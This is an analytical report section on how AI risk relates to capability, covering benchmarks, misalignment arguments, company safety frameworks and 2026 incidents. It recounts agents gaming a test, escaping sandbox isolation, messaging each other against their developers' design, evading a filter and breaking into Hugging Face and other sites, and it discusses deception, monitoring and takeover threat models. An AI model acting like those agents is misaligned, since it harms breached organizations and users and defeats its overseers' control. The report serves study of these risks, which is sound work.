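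Reliability can also vary between whole runs. *Beyond accuracy* ran twelve models three times each on a medical assessment task. Several were flawless on one run and failed to complete another. A test that included only the flawless run would have ranked them among the best.

### How fewer errors can do more harm

Suppose a hospital's pharmacists ask an old model 10,000 questions about drug doses and check its answers. The numbers here are invented. The model makes 1,000 errors. Of these, 900 are obvious, such as a dose a hundred times too large, and 100 are subtle, such as a normal dose for a patient with poor kidney function. The pharmacists catch 98 percent of the obvious errors they check and half of the subtle ones.

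A new model makes only 200 errors. It no longer makes most of the obvious ones, but it still makes the 100 subtle ones. After a few months without seeing a ridiculous answer, the pharmacists start checking only half of its answers.

| Invented figures | Old model | New model, every answer checked | New model, half checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Obvious errors missed | 18 | 2 | 51 |
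| Subtle errors missed | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| Total errors missed | 68 | 52 | 126 |

If the pharmacists keep checking everything, a new model that makes 80 percent fewer errors reduces the number they miss by only 24 percent, because the remaining errors are hard to spot. If they check half, they miss almost twice as many errors as they did with the old model. The new model becomes more harmful than the old one once they skip more than about 11 percent of their checks.

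The example depends on the new model mainly reducing errors that people would have caught anyway. If it had also cut subtle errors to 20, the pharmacists would have missed 66 errors while checking half the answers, about as many as with the old model. Zhou and colleagues found a similarly uneven improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. GPT-4 improved mainly on medium and hard questions, and still failed on some easy ones that users might not think to check.

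### What rises, falls and bends

Taken together, the experiments don't support one curve for all kinds of danger.

| Property | What happens as models become more capable |
|---|---|
| Errors on ordinary questions | Fall |
| Knowledge useful for attacks | Rises |
| Variety of harmful text | Probably rises |
| Severity of harmful text | May rise, but the evidence is weak |
| Falling for a distractor task | Often rises, then falls |
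| Wrong answers in place of no answer | Rose in models up to 2023; now varies with training |
| Sycophancy | Rose in models up to 2024; now varies by company |
| Incoherence of errors | Falls on easy questions; level or rising on hard ones |

Stronger models fairly reliably have more knowledge and skill, but how often a model flatters, refuses or admits ignorance depends much more on what the company rewards in training. This supports the view that capability increases what a model could do in the wrong hands, but gives much less support to the idea that a more capable model will behave worse with an ordinary user.

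### From test results to harm

These experiments mostly measured how often a model produces a certain kind of text, and none measured an injury or a financial loss. That rate is close to *p* in the harm formula, but it leaves out how many people use the model and what they do with its replies.

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on a pass or fail score. Only 36 tests distinguished levels of severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels. A model that insults 100 people could therefore look worse than one that helps one person make a weapon. The researchers also warn that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm, and they recommend combining failure rates with estimates of how often dangerous requests occur in real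 use. This can reveal a tenfold difference in risk between models with similar scores.

For misuse, the important comparison is with what people could already do using a search engine. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. Its main measure, uplift, is the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. If 10 percent of participants can complete a task alone and 30 percent can with a model, the uplift is 3.

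Uplift is a much closer measure of harm than a refusal rate, but it can mislead because it is a ratio. A rise in the success rate from 0.1 to 1 percent is an uplift of 10, while a rise from 40 to 80 percent is an uplift of only 2, even though it adds far more successful attempts. Researchers also have to use harmless substitutes for the most dangerous tasks, and success on a substitute may not predict success on the real task. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the uplift studies companies have published so far often had too few participants or lacked a proper comparison group.

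## Frontier models and agents in 2026

Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. The strongest case that they are also the most dangerous is about misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend. People can usually notice and stop a weak misaligned model, but a strong one might hide what it is doing or find ways to continue when people try to stop it.

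In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems during a test, although nobody had told them to. The known damage from such episodes is much smaller than that of Robodebt or the 737 MAX crashes, so they support the view that harm rises with capability or autonomy mainly through what they suggest about later, stronger models.

### Why risk could rise with capability

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* sets out the argument. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

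The researcher expects serious misalignment to become more likely as models improve. Misalignment is "serious" here if a model strategically deceives its developers and works against them, and they neither notice it nor train it out. Developers can often read a model's reasoning because the model writes it down, but a model that can reason well without writing it down could plan a deception that nobody would see.

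More capable models will also get more access. When the researcher wrote, companies mostly kept AI out of high-stakes work because it wasn't good enough, and people checked its output where mistakes would be serious. Once a model can do valuable work alone, checking everything it does wastes much of that value. The researcher therefore expects companies to run powerful models on a huge scale with little supervision.

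A more capable model can also do more with the same access. Quietly sabotaging a company's security or safety research takes skill, and so does escaping the company's control. Taking over the world would be much harder, because after escaping, the AI would still have to outcompete humanity.

In the harm formula, misalignment adds to p, wider access raises N, and both wider access and greater skill raise s and lower c. These effects multiply, so if each of the three changes doubled expected harm, together they would make it eight times as large.

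However, companies decide how much access to give a model. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, and a developer could give a stronger model the same permissions as a weaker one. The researcher doubts that companies will limit autonomy, because autonomous models would be so productive. This prediction is more about companies than about AI, and Robodebt makes it plausible because the scheme's savings depended on involving as few staff as possible.

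The researcher also quantifies the risk by comparing it to a chance of AI takeover. A rating of 5 percent means the researcher considers the risk about as bad as a 5 percent chance that AI takes over.

| What the AI can do | Guessed risk without special safeguards | Reduction needed to get back to 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| Make AI research 3 times as fast | 0.25% | None |
| Make AI research 10 times as fast | 5% | 95% |
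| Fully automate AI research | 25% | 99% |

These are one researcher's guesses, which Redwood Research presents as very uncertain. They assume that a company takes precautions that are useful for other reasons but makes no special effort against hidden misalignment. The actual risk could therefore fall as capability rises, but only if safeguards improved very quickly. Safeguards would have to remove 99 percent of the risk from an AI that fully automates AI research to make it as safe as the least capable AI in the table.

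The researcher guesses that the risk is 20 times higher at a tenfold speedup than at a threefold one. The researcher expects risk to rise rapidly around the time AI can replace a large share of human intellectual work, and to be much lower before then. This makes the argument hard to test early, because someone who thinks the danger is imaginary would also expect few disasters so far.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

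In the July 2026 test, OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. To see their full ability, it had turned off some of the safeguards that its public products use, and it relied on isolation from the internet to contain the models. The models got around that isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, the AI company whose researchers had argued a year earlier against building fully autonomous agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never meant to release.

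The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents that were stuck rarely gave up, and some searched for answers elsewhere. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but they exchanged messages, and 93 percent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's grading program would require more. They continued to attack Hugging Face for days without improving their scores.

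High capability was almost certainly necessary for this. A model that couldn't find and combine several unfamiliar security flaws would have remained stuck, however badly it behaved. But OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards, set tasks that might be impossible, and missed an earlier warning. One of its teams had noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't realize what was happening.

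Model size is a poor explanation for why the research model played a larger role in the break-in than GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model of comparable scale. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating and unauthorized communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. It thinks this training reinforced the cheating, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the test.

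### Counting the episodes

By September, the review had grown beyond one break-in. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which frontier models did something outside evaluators would consider a problem. Examples include attempts to escape a sandbox (an isolated test environment), avoid monitoring or take over websites.

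That total includes both successful and failed attempts, and both real-world events and tests in which companies were trying to make a model misbehave. Companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehavior produces a large count. At 1.5 percent, two million tests would produce 30,000 episodes.

The rate itself depends greatly on the test:

| Test | What counted | Rate |
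|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute test of Claude Mythos 5 | Unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations | 9 of 43 runs (21%) |
| Anthropic's adversarial test of Claude Opus 5.5 | Attempts to escape a sandbox | 1.5% of runs |
| Anthropic's first scan of past cybersecurity tests | Unauthorized access to other organizations' systems | 3 in about 141,000 transcripts (0.002%) |

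The highest rate comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards. In the Opus 5.5 test, the model could solve the task only by escaping. The lowest rate comes from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), which describes tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had left it online.

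Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, among transcripts that its first scan had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The low rate is only limited reassurance, because just 9.2 million of those transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a closer look. In most of the transcripts, the model probably had no opportunity to break into anything.

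These rates cannot show whether stronger models misbehave more often, because the tests differed in the models' access, their safeguards, and what counted as misbehavior.

### Two pauses and the damage so far

OpenAI has paused some of its training twice. The first pause followed the Hugging Face incident and lasted two weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a newsletter that collects reports from several outlets. The second followed an agent's escape from its sandbox on 20 September. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes, but staff didn't stop the training until two and a half hours later. OpenAI resumed the training on 1 October.

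Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in much less time than that, so an early alarm provides little protection if people can't act on it quickly. But a pause is weak evidence about the size of the danger, because a company could be pausing after finding something alarming or being careful after a public embarrassment.

The known effects of the episodes include the following:

- At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on dozens of servers, obtained limited private data and gained access credentials. The incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data.
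- OpenAI agents posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on public websites. OpenAI has worked to remove most of them but couldn't notify the users.
- OpenAI agents breached an Australian government website. The prime minister said the breach involved databases run by the national healthcare system.
- OpenAI agents caused a shutdown at RubyGems, a service for sharing code.
- OpenAI agents accessed a United Nations trade data site more than 16,000 times and got around a filter meant to block them.

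This harmed people's privacy and the organizations that had to investigate and repair their systems. The list is incomplete because many episodes aren't public yet, but Mills reports that most of those under review are not known to have caused real-world harm. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Hugging Face break-in the most severe incident the company had seen.

OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's servers without permission, whereas in the earlier disasters people had given MCAS control of the stabilizer and Robodebt's calculation the force of a debt notice. A capable enough agent can acquire authority that people meant to withhold, so capability and authority aren't fully independent. Boeing could make MCAS safer by limiting how far it moved the stabilizer, because MCAS had no way to remove the limit. That kind of limit is less reliable for a system that can find flaws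 in it.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models as low. One of its main claims was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities that would help them act harmfully without anyone noticing.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed that argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

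The review was fairly light. METR's researchers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it made no redactions. The internal version included examples Anthropic withheld from the public, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A model that is safe mainly because it can't do much damage will stay safe only until it can. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a catastrophe happens only if a model is able to cause one, it tries to, and the safeguards fail. If the chance that it is able is 1 percent, the chance that an able model tries is 10 percent, and the chance that the safeguards then fail is 20 percent, the overall risk is 0.02 percent. If a better model raises the first number to 50 percent and the other two stay the same, the risk rises 50-fold,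 to 1 percent. To bring it back to 0.02 percent through safeguards alone, the developer would have to cut their failure rate from 20 to 0.4 percent.

This is a strong argument for capability thresholds. If a lack of capability is the main thing preventing catastrophes of this kind, a developer needs to know when a model is about to gain that capability and must have better safeguards ready by then. The argument applies to such catastrophes, but thresholds wouldn't have helped with Robodebt, where the averaging rule never became more capable.

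Anthropic's risk ratings have also risen as its models have improved. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged that models from the summer of 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a catastrophe through misaligned actions. According to a security blogger's analysis, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the misalignment rating rose from "very low" to "low" between the company's two reports of 2026. The analysis also reports that the rating for known types of chemical and biological weapon got worse after Anthropic discovered that one of its automated filters had had a gap for 11 months. That change seems to have been caused by the faulty safeguard rather than by greater capability.

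Thresholds also require someone to notice when a model crosses them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. The models had solved almost all of Anthropic's best tests of that ability, so the tests could no longer measure further progress.

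Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. METR had access to a lot of private data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Even the people who saw it were uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

### More software flaws, and more attacks on them

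There is better data on cybersecurity than on misalignment. Security researchers publish the software flaws they find in a shared catalog, and some firms track which of those flaws attackers use. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 flaws for 2026 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck, which counts slightly differently, had passed 100,000 the day before. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the increase to AI.

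VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit has remained near 1.4 percent, so the number of exploited flaws doubles when the total doubles.

| | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded flaws (CVE.ICU) | 48,150 | 97,664 |
| Share exploited (VulnCheck) | About 1.4% | About 1.4% |
| Implied number exploited | About 670 | About 1,370 |

Google also found an increase, using a much narrower count: 141 flaws were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, in *Google*). At that pace, the full-year total would be about 210, an increase of two-thirds. Google attributes the growth mainly to attackers quickly exploiting serious flaws that software makers had already disclosed. AI may help attackers work out what an update fixed by comparing the old and new versions of a program.

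Like incident counts, these numbers don't measure damage. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) says a severity score isn't enough and advises security teams to also consider whether attackers are using a flaw, how exposed their systems are and how much an attack would harm them.

More recorded flaws can be a good sign, because the flaws were already in the software and a company can't fix one it doesn't know about. As of July, attackers had used about 1 percent of the flaws found with AI, and a VulnCheck researcher thought that AI was helping researchers more than attackers for now (Poireault 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). But disclosing a flaw also tells attackers where to look, and customers remain vulnerable until they install the fix.

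In an invented example, a program has 100 hidden flaws, and without AI, attackers would find and exploit 10 of them. With AI, defenders find and publish 80, and attackers find and exploit 5 of the other 20. If customers install updates quickly, attackers might exploit only 5 percent of the published flaws, or 4, for a total of 9. If customers are slower, attackers might exploit 10 percent, or 8, for a total of 13. The same AI tools could therefore reduce or increase attacks, depending on how fast customers install updates.

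The Hugging Face incident also gives some support to the defenders' side. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that Hugging Face's security team, with help from its own AI agents, detected and stopped the intrusion before it knew where the attack came from. The team was already using open models to contain and investigate the attack. OpenAI argues that advanced models can help other security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. It has a commercial interest in this claim, but Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, also called for broad access for defenders (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)).

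The evidence therefore indicates that the number of exploited flaws rose as AI became more capable. It doesn't yet show how much AI contributed to that rise, or whether total damage would have been lower without AI.

### How much the quiet record should reassure anyone

Capable agents have so far done little damage compared with the simple systems in earlier cases, perhaps partly because the agents are unreliable. *Will AI Harm Us?* (Skorburg, 2026) argues that current agents' capability is far ahead of their reliability, and that this gap protects people from an AI takeover for now. An AI that makes frequent mistakes would struggle to carry out a long plan against human opposition. If so, a more reliable model could be better for ordinary users and still increase the chance of catastrophe.

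Unreliability protects people less when failures have few consequences for the agents and they can try many times. If 500 agents each make one independent attempt at a break-in, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is more than 99 percent. The agents at Hugging Face got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests, but they still broke in. Taking over the world would require many more steps, and some failures would alert people, so we can't use this calculation to estimate how likely a takeover is.

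A harder problem for the case is that nobody can check forecasts of catastrophe against a record of past ones. The estimates also differ widely. Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts the 25 percent chance of human extinction within a few decades given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with experts' estimates of a 0.3 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. The experts' estimates are much lower even though catastrophe is a broader category than extinction.

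A few more years without a catastrophe would do little to show which forecast is right. If Amodei's 25 percent were spread evenly over 25 years, the chance of no extinction in the next four would be about 95.5 percent. The experts' forecast implies about a 99.7 percent chance of no catastrophe by 2030. Someone who started with equal odds on the two forecasts would favor the experts' by only about 51 to 49 after four such years.

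*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. A year without a takeover would count somewhat more against that view than against longer-range forecasts, though not decisively, because Christiano describes only a possibility. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) states that no settled methods exist for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control. Good results on alignment tests may mean only that training taught the models to pass them.

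Incidents can test parts of the forecasts, however. Agents have now broken into real systems without being instructed to, and have cooperated across tasks that their developers had meant to separate. Before 2026, someone could have doubted that either would happen. We can't estimate the chance of a takeover from these incidents, but the argument that one could happen is more credible now that some of its steps have occurred.

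Another objection is that a focus on the frontier neglects the harm done by weaker models. The Belgian man's chatbot ran on a small open model, and in HarmProfile the severity of harmful text had no clear relationship with capability. In cybersecurity, according to Cornelißen, VulnCheck credits Anthropic's flaw-finding program with only 442 of the flaws recorded in 2026, or about 0.5 percent. Other people, many of them using AI tools to search code, found most of the flaws.

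Open models can be especially hard to control because anyone can run a copy without the developer monitoring it. A weaker open model might therefore do more harm than a stronger one with good safeguards. Capability still matters, though. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to soon have abilities comparable to those of the models in the July incident. If that happens, a developer's safeguards on its own frontier model will delay other people's access to those abilities but won't prevent it.

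The main reply to the record of little harm so far is that a catastrophe need happen only once. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) argues that if researchers build AI smarter than people with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. After the 737 MAX crashes, investigators found the fault and Boeing redesigned the software. Nobody would be left to make such a fix after human extinction, so waiting for harm before adding safeguards would be a bad policy for this kind of AI, even if it works well for ordinary products.

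Small risks also add up across models. If 20 models each had an independent 0.25 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one caused one would be about 5 percent.

This reply explains why a small probability can matter, but it can't show what the probability is or that it rises with capability. The same argument could be made about any imaginable disaster. The claim that risk rises still depends on the reasons in Redwood Research's argument, and the incidents of 2026 support some of those reasons better than others. They are good evidence that stronger agents can do more with their access and can gain access nobody gave them, but weaker evidence of serious misalignment. OpenAI's agents seem to have been trying to pass a test, and didn't need any lasting aim of their own to break into another company.

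## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework, a company policy for preventing AI disasters. Each relies on capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. The frameworks therefore assume that the risk of disaster rises with capability. This assumption covers only disasters, so most of the everyday harm in the earlier cases isn't evidence against it.

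### From a threat to a safeguard

A company starts with a threat model, a specific account of how AI could contribute to a disaster. It works out what ability an AI model would need to do this, tests new models for that ability, and requires safeguards once a model has it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it could significantly help someone with roughly an undergraduate science degree obtain and deploy a known type of chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic then screens conversations with automated filters, exempts only trusted users, pays outsiders to find ways around the filters, and tightens security against theft of the model. The other three thresholds concern new types of chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems in trusted positions, and the automation of research.

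Testing whether a model has crossed a threshold is the least definite part of this chain. Since October 2024, Anthropic has asked for an argument that a model is far enough from a threshold, instead of a pass on tests chosen in advance, because fixed tests could miss new dangers or lead to too much caution. In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

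Anthropic has also changed how it treats autonomy. Its 2023 policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. A year later, the company decided that this level of ability didn't justify those safeguards and should lead to further testing instead.

Companies word their thresholds differently even for the same danger. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, collected the ones for cyberattacks, including these:

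| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber Uplift Level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
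| Anthropic, 2025 version | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks |

The wording in version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to a statement about risk because it refers to expected harm. Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, even though AI agents broke into several organizations' systems over the past year. A separate compliance document does sort cyberattacks into tiers.

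### How one model crossed a threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model rated High until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk. A Critical rating requires safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The Critical threshold has already affected a model. Requiring safeguards during development makes sense for hacking, because a model that can break into well-defended systems is dangerous even before release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

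On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical. The company cited this and the Hugging Face incident as signs of growing risk, and described plans to secure its research systems and monitor more of its models' written reasoning. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company had also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) and was preparing a new version of the framework.

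Two weeks later, after further tests, OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* calls it the company's first model to reach this level and sets out stronger safeguards for its release.

Here the threshold worked roughly as intended, because evidence about what a model could do led to stronger safeguards before its public release. But OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and decided when the risk was low enough. Its internal Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject, subject to oversight by a board committee.

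### What the frameworks assume

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's policy concerns "catastrophic risk", which it describes as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilization of global systems. Both companies address the definitions used in laws in separate documents.

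None of the earlier disasters comes close to meeting these definitions. The 737 MAX crashes killed hundreds of people, not thousands, and $200 billion is more than 400 times what Knight Capital lost.

The frameworks therefore depend on a link between capability and risk only for severe harm, and even there risk doesn't have to rise with every increase in capability. A threshold works if models below it are very unlikely to cause severe harm in any job people give them. Above it, risk could rise, stay level or fall, because the company has to assess those models anyway. Similarly, a sign that bars trucks over four meters from a tunnel works if every shorter truck fits, whether or not a six-meter truck would do more damage than a five-meter one.

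Robodebt and the Arkansas home-care algorithm are thus poor objections to the frameworks, because a framework that doesn't prevent wrong debt notices could still prevent a pandemic. The two cases do show that society needs other rules for simple systems, and a framework would be a bad substitute for those rules. Anthropic agrees that catastrophic risks aren't the only ones that matter.

Capability thresholds are harder to apply to chatbots, because many small harms can add up to a severe one. Even a 1 percent rise in the suicide rate among ChatGPT's users would mean thousands of extra deaths within a few years, and it would not cross any threshold for weapons, hacking or automated research.

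### Authority below the threshold

The simple systems do support a more serious objection, which is that people can give a model that falls below every capability threshold enough authority to cause a catastrophe. The primitive computers behind the 1980 false missile alarm could have started a war if they had been able to launch missiles.

Anthropic's policy partly accounts for how a model is used. It refers to "capability or usage" thresholds, and the one for sabotage applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A company could therefore cross it by giving an unchanged model more access. But the threshold also requires some ability to pursue goals independently and to deceive, so a crude program that controls something vital, such as the Boeing 737 MAX's MCAS flight-control software, would not meet it.

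### Safeguards that improve with capability

A framework that works makes risk fall at each threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model just below a threshold adds 9 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a disaster. A slightly stronger model, just above the threshold, would add 11 in 100,000 without extra safeguards, but the safeguards remove 90 percent of that, leaving 1.1 in 100,000. The weaker model then adds about eight times as much risk as the stronger one.

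The safeguards are meant to reduce risk, so this fall is consistent with the frameworks. But it means that a model below a threshold isn't necessarily safer than one above it. It also gives companies a reason to set thresholds well below the level they fear. Anthropic used to require a sixfold safety margin in its testing, but dropped the figure in 2024 because the science of evaluation couldn't support such precise predictions.

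Anthropic's chief executive makes a broader version of this point in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He writes that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. This is plausible, but also convenient for someone whose company builds such models.

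### Ladders and gates

Risk also depends on who can use a model. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, describes this using ladders and gates. One way to apply the metaphor is to treat a model's help as a ladder and everything else an attack requires, such as money, equipment or a way to collect a ransom, as a gate. The model's help is then most useful to someone who has everything else but couldn't carry out the attack without it.

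In this invented example, three groups use the same model to attack computer systems:

| Who has access | Number who try each year | Chance of success without the model | Chance with it | Extra successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.4 |
| Organized criminals | 50 | 2% | 10% | 4 |
| State hackers | 5 | 80% | 84% | 0.2 |

Amateurs gain little from the model because most of them still can't complete a step that an attack requires, and state hackers gain little because they could already carry out attacks without it. If the developer could keep organized criminals from using the model, extra attacks would fall from 4.6 to 0.6 a year with no change in the model's capability. The developer would lose that option if it published the model for anyone to download.

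Real attackers vary just as much. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organizations in a month, demanding ransoms of up to $500,000. Later that year, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a spying campaign.

Some thresholds specify the attacker. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons concerns people with basic technical training, and its threshold for new weapons concerns a team with something like millions of dollars and several recent PhDs. Magic, a company that develops AI for programming, refers to a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Specifying the attacker is better than using a test score alone, but companies still have to guess how many such people exist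 and what else is stopping them.

### Limits on risk instead of capability

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes the more direct approach of setting risk thresholds, which define how much risk is too much. For example, a threshold might be that a model must not increase the chance of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

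Suppose a company decides that no model may add more than 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $100 billion cyberattack. It estimates that 100 criminal groups might attempt one, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, for a total chance of about 0.01 percent a year. With a new model, each group's chance would rise to 5 in a million and the total to 0.05 percent. The model would add 0.04 points, four times the limit, so the company must find safeguards that remove at least three-quarters of the added risk.

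Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled because they directly concern what people want to avoid. In the example, the limit accounts for the number of attackers and the strength of the safeguards, which a test of hacking skill would leave out. But risk is much harder to estimate reliably. No existing test can distinguish a chance of 5 in a million from one of 50 in a million. If each group's chance with the model were really 50 in a million, the model would add 0.49 points and the safeguards would have to remove about 98 percent of the added risk.

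Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that a company first define a risk threshold, then use it to set capability thresholds, and base its decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. In the example, a model reaches the 0.01-point limit if it doubles each group's chance of success. Security experts might judge that a model could do this once it can break into a certain kind of practice network unaided, and the company would then test for that ability. The experts could still be wrong, but outsiders could see their reasoning and challenge it. Koessler and colleagues think regulators ultimately have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is acceptable.

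Jackson and colleagues also want thresholds based on probabilities. They suggest Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked probabilities that analysts update as evidence arrives, and demonstrate them on phishing (tricking people into giving away passwords or money). This is a sensible way to combine test results with information about attackers, but the result still depends on the numbers people put in.

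Capability can be difficult to measure too. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Doubling the speed would fit two years of gains into one, an 81-fold increase.

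In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the second condition would not be met if AI tools merely kept progress from slowing down. Suppose the yearly gain would have fallen from ninefold to threefold without those tools, but they kept it at ninefold. The tools would have doubled the speed of progress, since a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains, yet the model would not have crossed the threshold. This is defensible because Anthropic aims to detect a runaway acceleration, but it means AI could be doing a large share of the research before the threshold applies.

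### When every new model is compared with the last one

Some thresholds measure a model's danger relative to what is already available. Amazon's cyber threshold, for instance, covers only the help a model gives beyond other publicly available research or tools. This makes sense because withholding a model does little to stop an attacker who can get the same help elsewhere.

However, the comparison can make rising risk look normal. If each new model is 10 percent more useful to attackers than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases attackers have about 2.6 times as much help. Each company can also justify its own risk by pointing to its competitors'. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken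 across the industry.

For new chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic avoids part of the problem by comparing its models with a fixed baseline, a world that has only the best AI of 2023. It also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks, even when its own models add little to the risk from other developers' models. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on a comparison with other developers' models, Anthropic's board and the separate trust that helps oversee the company must both approve the risk report.

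### How much the frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored 12 company frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 54 percent.

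| Area | Median score | Score with every company's best practice combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification of risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation of risks | 17% | 39% |

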